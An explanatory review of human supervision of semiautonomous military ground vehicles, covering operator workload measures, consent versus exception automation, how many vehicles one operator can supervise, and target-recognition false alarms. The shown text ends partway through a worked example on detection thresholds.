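# Human supervision of semiautonomous ground vehicles: workload, false target alarms, emergency stops and operator displays

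## What supervising a semiautonomous ground vehicle involves

A semiautonomous ground vehicle is an unmanned vehicle that drives itself between points but depends on a person to make some decisions and help it recover from problems. Armies want them for scouting, carrying supplies, clearing mines and bringing back the wounded. The supervisor sits in another vehicle, in a room or behind cover. They plan what the unmanned vehicle will do, watch it through its sensors and step in when something goes wrong. Most of the research on how people do this work comes from US Army field trials and simulations since about 2003.

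### One mission in order

Suppose an operator has to get one vehicle four kilometers up a valley to watch a road junction. She supervises it through the screen and controls of an operator control unit. These units vary considerably in size. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a workshop summary on their design, mentions a 17-inch screen, a 12-inch tablet and a handheld device. On the map, she marks waypoints for the vehicle to pass in order, then loads the route. The vehicle drives from one waypoint to the next, using its own sensors to pick a path over the ground between them. This is called waypoint driving, and while it goes well she doesn't have to steer.

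The operator also checks possible targets. A camera on the vehicle sweeps the hillside, and software marks anything that may be a target. This is called automatic target recognition (ATR), or usually aided target recognition (AiTR) when a person confirms each mark. For example, the software draws a box around a shape two kilometers away, at the edge of a wood. The operator enlarges the image and sees a rusted tractor. This is a false alarm, a report of a target where there is none. If the software failed to report a real tank in the same wood, that would be a miss, and nothing on her screen would draw her attention to the tank.

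While she looks at the tractor, the vehicle reaches a fallen tree and halts. She notices some seconds later and switches to teleoperation, which means driving the vehicle remotely, usually by joystick and video. She backs it up, steers it around the tree and switches back to autonomous driving, and the vehicle resumes its route at the next waypoint. All of this counts as one intervention, which is any occasion when a person takes over, corrects or restarts the vehicle's own driving. An emergency stop, unlike the ordinary halt at the tree, is a command or automatic reaction that halts the vehicle immediately for safety, for example when a soldier steps in front of it. The vehicle then stays where it is until someone deliberately restarts it.

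Interventions took a noticeable share of the time in early field runs. At the November 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported on 600 kilometers of runs by the Army's experimental unmanned vehicles. According to the National Research Council summary, the vehicles covered 93 percent of the distance by themselves at Fort Indiantown Gap and 96 percent at an urban site, but drove themselves only about 88 percent of the time, and each intervention lasted one to three minutes. The gap makes sense because a vehicle in trouble covers little ground while somebody sorts out the problem. These figures are now out of date. In 2023, vehicles from an off-road program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to eleven miles at up to 25 miles per hour, according to Army Technology.

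### What the operator has to keep in mind

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisory roles: the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. The roles usually come in that order and may repeat within one mission. They also depend on one another, because a badly planned route requires more monitoring and intervention later.

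Monitoring is only useful if it produces situation awareness. The review uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perception of what is happening around the vehicle, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. In the valley, the operator perceives that the vehicle has stopped. She comprehends that a tree blocks the track and that the vehicle is in full view of the far slope. She projects that a detour through the stream bed will bring it to the junction after dark. An operator can reach the first level without the other two, even with a screen full of accurate status lights.

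An operator who ignores the vehicle until it requests help may miss errors that its software cannot detect. In a 2006 experiment by Chadwick, people supervised one, two or four simulated semiautonomous ground vehicles. Some of the errors were contextual, meaning that the vehicle was working correctly but doing the wrong thing for the circumstances, such as following a poor path. The software could not recognize these errors, so it sent no request for help. Chen and colleagues report that limits of attention hurt performance most when people had to find contextual errors and redirect the vehicle.

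### Approving each action, or overriding some of them

How much the operator has to do between takeovers depends on what the software may do without her agreement. The review reproduces a ten-step scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The scale runs from level 1, where the person makes every decision and takes every action, to level 10, where the computer does all of it and the person has no say. The middle of the scale matters most for ground vehicles. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion once the operator approves, which researchers call management by consent (the term also covers levels 3 and 4). At level 6, called management by exception, the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

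The difference between management by consent and management by exception matters when the operator is busy with something else. If the track forks, a vehicle under management by consent waits until she answers, so her inattention delays it. Under management by exception, the vehicle takes the left fork when the veto period runs out. If that is the wrong turn, the result may be a two-minute delay or the loss of the vehicle.

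Evidence on which arrangement works better comes mostly from aviation. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, most airline pilots preferred consent in normal conditions because it left them more control, but preferred exception under time pressure and high workload, or when the task was very complex or not critical. In the same researchers' 2001 simulation, pilots short of time often failed to notice a conflict before they approved the action, especially when the automation did more than they expected, so requiring consent may not be a reliable safeguard.

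Experiments with simulated unmanned aircraft, also covered in the review by Chen and colleagues, had conflicting results. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues gave people one, two or four aircraft and found that mission efficiency and situation awareness were best under management by consent, although people did extra work double-checking an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. When the team compared management by consent with management by exception again in 2004, consent had no significant advantage. In a 2006 experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, operators with four aircraft each perceived and understood the situation best under management by exception, but they also wrongly destroyed more targets than they did with less automation.

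The aircraft in those studies could not get stuck behind obstacles on the ground, so the results apply only loosely to ground vehicles. They give some support for choosing between management by consent and management by exception separately for each function. Management by exception is tolerable for driving where a wrong turn is easy to correct. For weapons, the errors in Cummings and Mitchell's study are a strong argument for management by consent.

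### The people around the vehicle

One unmanned vehicle can keep several people busy. The operator plans the route, watches the driving and takes over when needed. A commander decides where the vehicle should go and what its reports mean for the rest of the unit, and may also authorize fire. A gunner searches for targets and engages them. Trials add a safety crew to prevent accidents, and its members may follow in a manned safety vehicle so that someone aboard can stop the unmanned one. DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports that a safety operator in a chase vehicle oversaw the program's first runs with nobody in the test vehicle, in March 2023. This arrangement is sensible on a test range, but in combat it would expose the people the unmanned vehicle is meant to keep out of danger.

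Armies would like to merge several of these jobs. Taking the driver out of a vehicle protects the driver, but it saves no manpower if the same soldier has to work at a console instead. Shoemaker's reasons for autonomy in 2004 included survivability, lower demand on the radio link, less supervisory work and a larger span of control, meaning that one person supervises many vehicles. According to the 2010 review, soldiers were expected to have other tasks while operating one or more robots.

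In a 2009 experiment, Chen and Joyner combined the jobs of gunner and robot operator. Participants found and fired on targets while managing a semiautonomous ground vehicle, teleoperating one, or monitoring one. They also occasionally answered simulated crew communications. Doing several complex tasks at once hurt performance. When the vehicle had some autonomy, participants could focus on the harder tasks and intervene in the driving only when necessary. The case for combining jobs therefore depends on how often the vehicle needs help.

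### How one weakness feeds another

The operator in the valley had to deal with a fallen tree and a false alarm, and each made the other harder to handle. Weak obstacle avoidance causes the vehicle to stop. At every stop, the operator looks away from the target alarms to check the driving video, and has to look back whenever there is a false alarm.

In a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants watched video from an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle, both on preplanned routes, and took control of the ground vehicle only to get it around an obstacle. They also had to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new position on the map. Half of the jumps came while the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. Accuracy was very low overall, and particularly low during those stops, even though the icons were in plain sight. Psychologists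 call this failure to notice visible changes "change blindness", and here the stop and flashing status bar helped to cause it.

Switching between tasks impairs an operator's performance even when she notices everything. In 2006, Squire and colleagues found that switching tasks in a simulated game with robots slowed people's responses by several seconds. Chen and colleagues add, based on Donald Norman's model of how people carry out tasks, that interruptions are most disruptive while someone is forming a plan or judging its result. An operator forms a plan when she works out a way around a tree, and moments later she judges the result as she watches whether the wheels clear the trunk.

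Dixon and colleagues found in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms hurt people's performance on the automated task more than an aid prone to misses did, and hurt their performance on a second, simultaneous task at least as much. For a vehicle operator, that second task may well be supervising the driving. Misses also take up the operator's time, since she searches the picture longer herself if she suspects that the software overlooks targets. In both cases she responds later the next time the vehicle stops, so it stands still for longer.

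The problems are linked, so fixing one can ease another. In a 2009 study, Wang and colleagues had people search for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. They suggested that, for large robot teams, automating path planning and other navigation work mattered more than improving target recognition. A single vehicle with a poor target detector might instead benefit more from better target recognition. The link also means that testing only the detector or only the driving will probably underestimate the trouble the two cause together.

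### Where ground vehicles stand in late 2026

The most complete recent demonstration of these roles took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026. US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could work ahead of its troops. DARPA brought four vehicles from RACER, the off-road program behind the 2023 runs. The program had already held its eighth and final driving experiment at Fort Irwin, California. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one vehicle climbed a hill while three waited behind. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away.

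The division of labor between operators and vehicles in DARPA's Fort Knox test was close to the mixed arrangement that the aircraft studies favor. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish press account of an Army article, operators set the route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and each detection reached a person as a cropped image. The vehicles moved, detected and tracked without human control, but they needed human consent to fire. They "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," DARPA's Jason Gregory said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. It is hard to judge how well the system worked because, as OKDIARIO notes, no figures for hits, misses or response times had appeared. It is also unclear how many people the four vehicles needed. A photo caption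 in Campbell and Slayton has one operator supervising all four, while the Spanish account has several operators watching from a room. DARPA planned a further test, with soldiers, for December.

The Army's other trials in 2026 covered many kinds of jobs. In the spring, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used ground vehicles and drones to breach mock defenses at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). Project Sandhills, at Fort Bragg in August, included a mine-clearing Ford F-250 that can drive itself or take commands from an operator. Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026) says the truck destroyed attacking drones with an "automated turret"; a separate Military Times report on the project says a counter-drone turret there needed a person's authorization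 to fire. In November, the Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany as part of its search for future formations, according to Singsit (2026) in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*. Experiments with supply robots for the Arctic were due next at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to Peck (2026) in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*.

All of these were trials, and plain teleoperation is still in use. The US Army's *Human-Machine Integration*, an account of an experimental robotics platoon, lists a teleoperated robotic dog and a small teleoperated robot that soldiers throw by hand.

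Ukraine has used far more ground vehicles, and has used them much more in combat. Mick Ryan, who wrote a 2018 report on human-machine teaming, describes an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground vehicles and aerial drones, and notes that the ground vehicles needed human operators. By autumn 2026, during the Ukrainian offensive around Lyman called Operation Vivaldi, ground vehicles were doing reconnaissance, mine laying and clearing, resupply, casualty evacuation and direct attack. President Zelenskyy had ordered 50,000 of them for the armed forces in April.

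These numbers are a poor measure of autonomy. Two retired US soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, observed in September 2026 that most of Ukraine's ground vehicles were still remotely operated or had only limited autonomy. According to Military Times' summary of their argument, the vehicles have shown the value of giving dangerous work to machines instead of people, but a brigade cannot expand its use of them very far if each one needs a soldier continuously at the controls.

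## Measuring the operator's workload and deciding how much to assign

A soldier who supervises a ground vehicle may also have a gun to fire, a radio to answer or a second vehicle to watch. Whether she can manage all of it depends on her workload, the share of her limited attention and effort that the tasks demand. Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they estimate it from the operator's ratings, her task performance, her heartbeat or a model of the job. These methods can produce different estimates for the same mission, so the choice of method matters when an army decides whether to add a vehicle or remove a crew member.

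### What each measure captures and misses

The standard questionnaire in this research is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a run, the operator rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, she also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that added more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight.

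Suppose the operator in the valley gives ratings of 80 for mental demand, 70 for temporal demand, 60 for effort, 40 for frustration, 30 for performance and 10 for physical demand, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times respectively. Her weighted score is (80×5 + 70×4 + 60×3 + 40×2 + 30×1 + 10×0) / 15, or about 65, while the plain average is about 48. Some researchers report the weighted score and others the plain one, so scores from two experiments may differ even if the work was equally hard. Scores may also differ because people tend to give higher ratings on a computer than on paper, according to evidence cited by Chen, Drexler and colleagues in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission* (2008).

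The main weakness of NASA-TLX is that it does not show when workload was high during a run. The operator gives one set of ratings for the whole run, so if she had half an hour of quiet driving, her ratings may not reveal two minutes in which she could not keep up.

With the Overall Workload scale, a quicker method, the operator gives a single rating from 0 to 100 during the run, so the ratings can show when the load peaked. Schipani, in *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, found a correlation of 0.819 between these ratings and NASA-TLX scores, which suggests that a single number measures total workload nearly as well. However, it does not identify the cause of the workload, and the operator may be too busy to answer when the rating matters most. The method also allows an experimenter who has watched an operator for several hours to provide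 the ratings instead, but those ratings are not self-reports.

Another problem with self-reports is that people can misjudge how they are doing. EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* (2026), an Army text, describes soldiers who used a simulator to try eight controllers for teleoperated ground vehicles. Some preferred one type but performed better with another. In *FleetScape* (2026), a test of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, pilots felt less aware of the situation as their fleets grew, yet their average score on questions about what was happening in the mission rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

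Secondary tasks measure workload without relying on self-report. The experimenter gives the operator an extra task, such as listening for a call sign, and takes a drop in performance on it as a sign that the main job leaves little attention to spare. But the extra task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, and a conscientious operator may keep up with it by giving the vehicle less attention. Secondary tasks can also be impractical outdoors. Schipani ruled out both secondary tasks and physiological recording because field conditions did not allow the equipment.

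Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to shrink under mental effort. In the 2008 study by Chen and colleagues, participants wore three electrodes on the chest and first sat for ten minutes with their eyes closed to provide a baseline. Software turned the rapid variation between beats into a running estimate of arousal. The researchers wanted to detect peaks in workload during a mission so that automation could help at those times. A heart monitor provides continuous readings without interrupting the operator. But fear, heat and physical movement also change the heartbeat, so nobody can tell from the readings alone whether the operator is struggling with the vehicle or reacting to gunfire.

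Task models estimate workload before anyone has built the vehicle. The US Army uses the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which simulates a crew at work. An analyst lists each person's tasks, how long they take and how much seeing, hearing, thinking and movement they require. The program runs through the mission, adds up simultaneous demands and counts the moments when someone has too much to do. This is a cheap way to compare crew arrangements, but the results depend on the analyst's list. If the list omits a vehicle sliding on wet ground, the model will not predict the extra work.

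Each measure misses something different, so researchers often combine them. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), which tries to estimate workload from how people speak, draws on an experiment in which people did four disaster-response tasks with a robot. The researchers modeled each task in IMPRINT, asked participants for ratings during the work and gave them NASA-TLX afterwards.

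### The XUV field experiments

Schipani's study, from about 2003, is the most detailed field record of how interventions add to the operator's workload. It covers 646 runs by the Army Research Laboratory's Experimental Unmanned Vehicle (XUV), a 3,500-pound four-wheeler with five cameras. The operator rode in a separate vehicle with a driver and an experimenter, while a manned safety vehicle followed the XUV. The operator watched a map and status display. The test rules allowed the operator to take over with a joystick only under about 15 conditions. The XUV could also request help, for example when it had backed up three times and still had no way past an obstacle.

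The experimenter collected Overall Workload ratings every five to ten seconds during interventions and less often the rest of the time. The operator completed NASA-TLX after each run. Schipani converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Site | Runs completed | Driving unaided | Interventions on the "easier" course | Interventions on the "harder" course | Mean workload during interventions | Mean workload otherwise |
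|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arid, Utah | 171 of 177 | 98.3% | 3 | 45 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Wooded, Pennsylvania | 155 of 181 | 93.5% | 110 | 67 | 7.75 | 2.4 |
| Urban, Pennsylvania | 264 of 288 | 91.7% | 48 | 58 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Across the three sites, the XUV did about 94.5 percent of its driving unaided and needed 331 interventions. Mean workload was 6.55 during interventions and 1.97 otherwise. The overall mean of 3.26 represents neither the interventions nor the long quiet stretches, and it would make the job look easy. Anyone deciding whether the operator can take on a second job should use the 6.55 figure, because the second job will continue while she frees the vehicle.

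The share of unaided driving was a poor guide to workload. The XUV drove slightly more of the wooded site by itself than of the urban one, but overall workload was rated 4.5 in the woods and 2.8 in the town. The number of interventions explains the ratings better, since there was almost one per run in the woods and about one in every three runs in the town. Schipani reports a correlation of 0.722 between the rate of intervention and workload.

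The most surprising result also came from the wooded site, where the course meant to be easier needed 110 interventions and the harder one needed 67. Independent military experts had laid out the easier course mostly on tank trails and the harder one across country, but rain then soaked the ground and unexpected snow made the vehicle slip. Frustration ratings rose significantly at this site and nowhere else. A unit that assigned extra duties according to how difficult a route looked on the map would have overloaded the operator on the supposedly easier course.

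Workload ratings tended to be higher on longer runs. In the town, they also tended to be higher for cautious patrols, in which the vehicle approached each waypoint deliberately, than for direct attacks. Neither the speed limit nor a line of sight to the XUV had a significant effect. Schipani suggests that there were too few takeovers to reveal a benefit from seeing the vehicle and that the speeds differed too little to show an effect, so these results do not settle whether either factor matters.

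On the NASA-TLX scales, time pressure accounted for about 33 percent of the workload, mental demand for 29 percent and frustration for 19 percent. Effort contributed about 12 percent and physical demand only 5 percent. This suggests that operators would benefit more from extra time to respond than from controls that are easier to move.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the main results come from two civilian technicians, one with about a year of teleoperation experience and the other with about three weeks on this system. The hundreds of runs provide a lot of data on those two people but very little on how much soldiers differ. Schipani found no significant difference between the two technicians, but reports a statistical power of 0.053 for comparing participants, so the test had almost no chance of detecting one. Six soldiers took part only in separate side trials.

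Schipani also scored any prompt that an operator did not answer during teleoperation as maximum workload. That may often have been right, but it means the scoring itself produced part of the expected difference. On the other hand, 6.55 is a simple average of the three sites. Counting each intervention equally would raise it to about 6.9, since the woods had both the most interventions and the highest ratings.

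The driving figures are out of date, because the vehicles at Fort Knox in 2026 drove themselves. Fewer takeovers should reduce average workload, but they may not make each takeover easier, and an operator who rarely drives will have less practice. Press accounts of the test give no workload ratings that could show how the change affected operators.

### Giving the gunner a robot

The two XUV operators had no other duties, but the Army was planning for soldiers to operate unmanned vehicles alongside other duties. *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006) describes a proposed platoon with three manned combat vehicles, each with a commander, a gunner and a driver, and an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle with no dedicated operator. One of the nine soldiers would have to operate it in addition to his or her normal job.

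In 2005, Mitchell used IMPRINT to model the crew with the robot assigned to the driver or the gunner. The gunner had the fewest moments of overload and so looked like the best candidate. But the simulated gunner sometimes stopped finding and engaging targets in order to attend to the robot, which could get the crew killed in combat.

Joyner tested the idea with people in a simulator, where gunners monitored, managed or teleoperated a robot, as in her 2009 study with Chen. She also had participants do the gunnery and robot tasks separately to measure how much each interfered with the other.

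Gunners with no robot detected 13.6 targets on average. Those who were also teleoperating a robot detected 9.3, about 31 percent fewer and the lowest of any condition. Gunners who monitored a robot and those who managed one scored in between. Participants detected 80.1 percent of the robot's targets when that was their only job, but 67.5 percent when they were also gunners. *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment*, the conference version of this research, reports that performance on the robot tasks also differed significantly among the three modes.

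Mitchell's model had therefore predicted the right danger, although measuring how many targets the gunner would miss took an experiment with people. A crew that depends on its gunner for protection probably can't accept a loss of nearly a third. If the gunner has to supervise the robot anyway, someone else should watch for threats whenever the robot needs teleoperation.

Autonomy reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. In related simulator work, people who had only a robot to attend to did worse when they teleoperated it than when it was semiautonomous. When they also had to handle gunnery and communications, they did the robot's task worse with the semiautonomous robot, probably because they relied on the automation and stopped checking it. A semiautonomous robot may therefore free the gunner to look for targets but get less attention than its own mission needs.

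The 2008 heart-rate study tested other combinations of duties, without gunnery. Sixty-four students from the University of Central Florida and the US Military Academy each ran four reconnaissance missions of up to 20 minutes in a simulated town. They teleoperated the robot in two missions and supervised a semiautonomous one in the other two. Target recognition software was available in one mission of each type. It listed every target in the scan area, so software errors were not a factor. One group did only the robot tasks. A second also watched four gauges, a third also listened for its call sign, and a fourth did both extra tasks.

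At the checkpoints, neither teleoperation nor the added tasks had a significant overall effect on how many targets participants identified. Average scores ranged from 76 to 98 percent across the combinations. But teleoperation had effects that these scores did not measure. When participants teleoperated, they rated their workload significantly higher and did significantly worse on questions about the situation around the robot. They had kept up their target scores by working harder and paying less attention to everything else, which would leave them less prepared for a surprise.

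Participants who reported good control over their attention detected more threats along the route when they teleoperated, while those who reported poor control did better with the semiautonomous robot. In Joyner's experiment, gunners with high spatial ability tended to find more targets. Armies could use tests of attention and spatial ability to select operators, but a questionnaire about one's own attention is a weak basis for choosing a soldier, and trained crews may not differ in the same ways as students in a laboratory.

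### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can look after by attending to each in turn. The usual estimate uses two figures. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it:

vehicles per operator = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

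If a vehicle drives for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, each 12-minute cycle takes 3 minutes of the operator's time. In theory, she can handle 12 / 3 = 4 vehicles, always helping one while the other three drive.

Four vehicles is the maximum, because it leaves the operator no free time and works only if the vehicles need help one after another. If all four reach the same stream and stop together, the last will wait nine minutes. If driving and help times were perfectly regular, no vehicle would have to wait after the first round, but real stops are irregular. In a standard queueing calculation where these times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around averages of 9 and 3 minutes, a stopped vehicle waits about three minutes for the operator, and on average only 2.4 of the four are driving. With two vehicles, the average wait falls to about 45 seconds.

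Switching between vehicles also takes time. Squire and colleagues measured delays of several seconds in 2006, but an operator who has not looked at a vehicle for nine minutes may need longer to work out where it is and why it stopped. If that takes a minute while the vehicle stands still, each cycle lasts 13 minutes and requires 4 minutes of her time, so she can handle at most 13 / 4 = 3.25, or three whole vehicles. If gunnery, radio calls and checking target alarms also take up a third of her time, the limit drops to about 2.2.

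Software can recover some of this loss. In a 2025 simulation, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternating between working with and without a system that prompted them to switch tasks and let them divide the work flexibly. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports a better balance between workload and performance with the system.

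Neglect time is the harder figure to get right. Shoemaker's vehicles drove themselves 88 percent of the time, but for much of that time someone had to watch for mistakes that the vehicle could not detect. Counting all of it as neglect time gives 100 / 12, or about eight vehicles per operator, which overstates how many one person can supervise. Neglect time should end when the operator needs to look at the vehicle again, even if she then finds that nothing is wrong.

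Field practice has stayed well below such estimates. Trials with more than one vehicle have also been small. Hill and Bodt (2007), in *A field experiment of autonomous mobility*, compared control of one XUV with control of two, using ratings from two soldiers. Morton (2012), in *HRI Literature Review*, a report for Canada's defence department, concluded that researchers had not achieved the goal of one operator for several robots in military applications.

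The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* reports that in July 2024 a US cavalry troop used two control vehicles to run four robotic combat vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions, and learned that it needed a third control vehicle. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that in that summer's testing one unit wanted three control vehicles for every two robots, where the Army had expected to need two. The accounts differ on the number of robots, but in both the unit needed more control vehicles than planned. Even on the Army's figures, with at least one operator in each control vehicle, three operators would run no more than four robots.

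The fan-out formula assumes that an operator deals with vehicles one at a time. Someone who can give one order to a whole group may be able to supervise many more. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on people who each commanded a robot swarm during a field exercise. An algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 workload estimates. That is encouraging, but those roughly 390 estimates would matter a great deal if they came during emergencies. The visual part of the workload also came from a model, although looking at screens is a large part of supervising a swarm.

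In *FleetScape*, pilots' average ratings on the ten-point Bedford workload scale rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33 as fleet size increased through three levels. Those pilots were flying drones, so a ground operator might reach her limit with fewer vehicles.

### Thirteen soldiers in a two-week simulation

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from an Army Research Laboratory study dated September 30, 2026, made public through a press account, Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). For two weeks, 13 soldiers operated a simulated formation against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation had a manned control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift program and a shared supply of small drones. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate. Their workload ratings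 stayed stable as the missions grew more complex.

This is good evidence that a crew can share the work of a mixed formation. It does not show how many vehicles one person can supervise, because there were far more soldiers than robotic combat vehicles. The harder missions may still have been more demanding, even though the ratings stayed stable. The soldiers had two weeks to practice, so they may have improved about as fast as the missions got harder. They may also have kept their workload steady by leaving some tasks undone, as Mitchell's simulated gunner did. Military Times does not report the ratings or the soldiers' performance on each task, which would help to separate these explanations.

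A simulation also leaves out much of what made the XUV operators' work hard. Soldiers at a simulator are not bouncing across country in a control vehicle or afraid of being hit, and the robot slides on snow only if the simulation includes snow. A stuck vehicle only delays them, whereas in the field someone might have to walk out under fire to recover it. Military Times also cites a second Army Research Laboratory study, on autonomous reconnaissance, which lists trust, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load as areas that need more research.

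Researchers are still working out how closely people's behavior in a simulator matches their behavior with real machines. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), which has a co-author from the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, compares people's trust, situation awareness, workload and strategy in the two settings. A similar comparison for the 13-soldier formation would repeat the missions outdoors with real vehicles, in good and bad weather, and record performance on every task alongside the ratings.

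## Deciding which target detections reach the operator

The operator in the valley stopped to look at a rusted tractor because software had drawn a box around it. It may examine thousands of shapes an hour, so someone has to decide beforehand how closely a shape must resemble a target before the software alerts her. If that threshold is too low, she will spend the mission checking false alarms like the tractor, but raising it too far may mean she never sees a real tank.

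### From the sensor to the alert

A thermal camera on the vehicle might turn the heat from a hillside into an image. The software first finds patches that stand out from their surroundings (detection). It then compares each patch with the kinds of object it learned in training (classification) and gives the match a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.83 for "tank". The score ranks the patches but isn't necessarily a probability, so 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean that 83 percent of such patches are tanks. The software doesn't show the operator patches that score below a set threshold.

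The software then tracks the remaining patches from one video frame to the next and may require several consistent detections before it treats them as one object. Finally, it works out where the object is and sends the operator control unit an alert, typically a cropped picture and an icon on the map.

Designs differ in how they divide these steps. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, describe robots on which one neural network drew the box and computed the score in a single pass. Other software then measured the distance to the object and used the robot's estimate of its own position to place the object on the map. An error in either the distance or the position estimate can make an alert show a real target in the wrong place.

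The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) notes that most work on small infrared targets examines single frames, without tracking, while a separate line of research deals with moving targets. At long range a vehicle may cover only a few pixels, which leaves little shape to classify, so its movement over several frames can be valuable evidence.

### Where false alarms come from

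Clutter is anything harmless that looks like a target to the sensor, such as a frisbee, which is roughly the size and shape of some mines. In April 2026 the US Army asked companies for software to find mines and obstacles during autonomous breaching. According to DefenseScoop's *Army eyeing automated target recognition tech to detect explosive hazards, battlefield obstacles* (2026), the software would have to cope with frisbees, tires, wheels and vegetation.

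Heat causes other mistakes. A rock that has been in the sun all afternoon can stay warmer than the ground around it after dark, and a recently parked tractor has a hot engine, much as a tank does. The detector can also miss a tank that has stood all night with its engine off, because the tank may be hard to tell from the hillside.

When the vehicle moves, the picture shifts, and nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Software that detects moving targets may therefore flag a nearby bush as one. Vibration also blurs the image, which can hide a real target or make a harmless shape harder to rule out.

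Unfamiliar terrain makes all of this worse, because the software was trained on targets and backgrounds from other places. Some of the best public evidence comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021. Teams of robots searched tunnels, underground city spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. One human supervisor per team reviewed the robots' reports and submitted a limited number for scoring. A report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five meters of its true position.

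*LiDAR-guided object search and detection in Subterranean Environments* (2022) reports that a laser-based method proposed 334 places to look for objects along one robot's path through the final course. Only 53.4 percent were correct, a lower share than in an earlier test in a natural environment, probably because the artificial surfaces reflected the laser differently. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, say that another team had to accept a high false alarm rate from its detectors to find enough objects in unfamiliar places.

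### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which Scurich (2022) traces to radar work in the Second World War, describes these errors. Each time the software examines an object, the outcome is a miss, a false alarm, a hit (the software reports a real target) or a correct rejection (it ignores a harmless object).

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports, which is different from the share of alerts that are false.

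If the scores of harmless objects are plotted as one bell curve and the scores of targets as another, further to the right, the curves overlap because some tractors score higher than some tanks. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and the software reports every object to its right. Moving the line left reports more targets but also more harmless objects, while moving it right reports fewer of both. Increasing d′ requires a better detector or better evidence.

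If both curves are normal and equally wide, sensitivity follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A detector with 90 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. One with 80 percent hits and 0.28 percent false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.77, which is also about 3.6. They could be the same detector with two different thresholds. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.)

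One hit rate and one false alarm rate are not enough to compare two products, because both rates change with the detection threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) recommends plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate across the whole range of thresholds. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and a better detector has a higher curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most took a narrower approach, relying on a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked results.

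In its April 2026 request, the Army wanted to reduce operators' workload significantly while at least matching trained operators on both detection and false alarms, according to DefenseScoop. If a product falls short on both, the buyer can't fix it by changing its threshold, because improving one rate makes the other worse.

### An hour of alerts

Suppose the software on one vehicle examines 10,000 objects in an hour, 10 of which are targets. The operator needs 20 seconds to check each alert. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

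| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.28% |
| Hits | 9 | 8 |
| Misses | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 100 | 28 |
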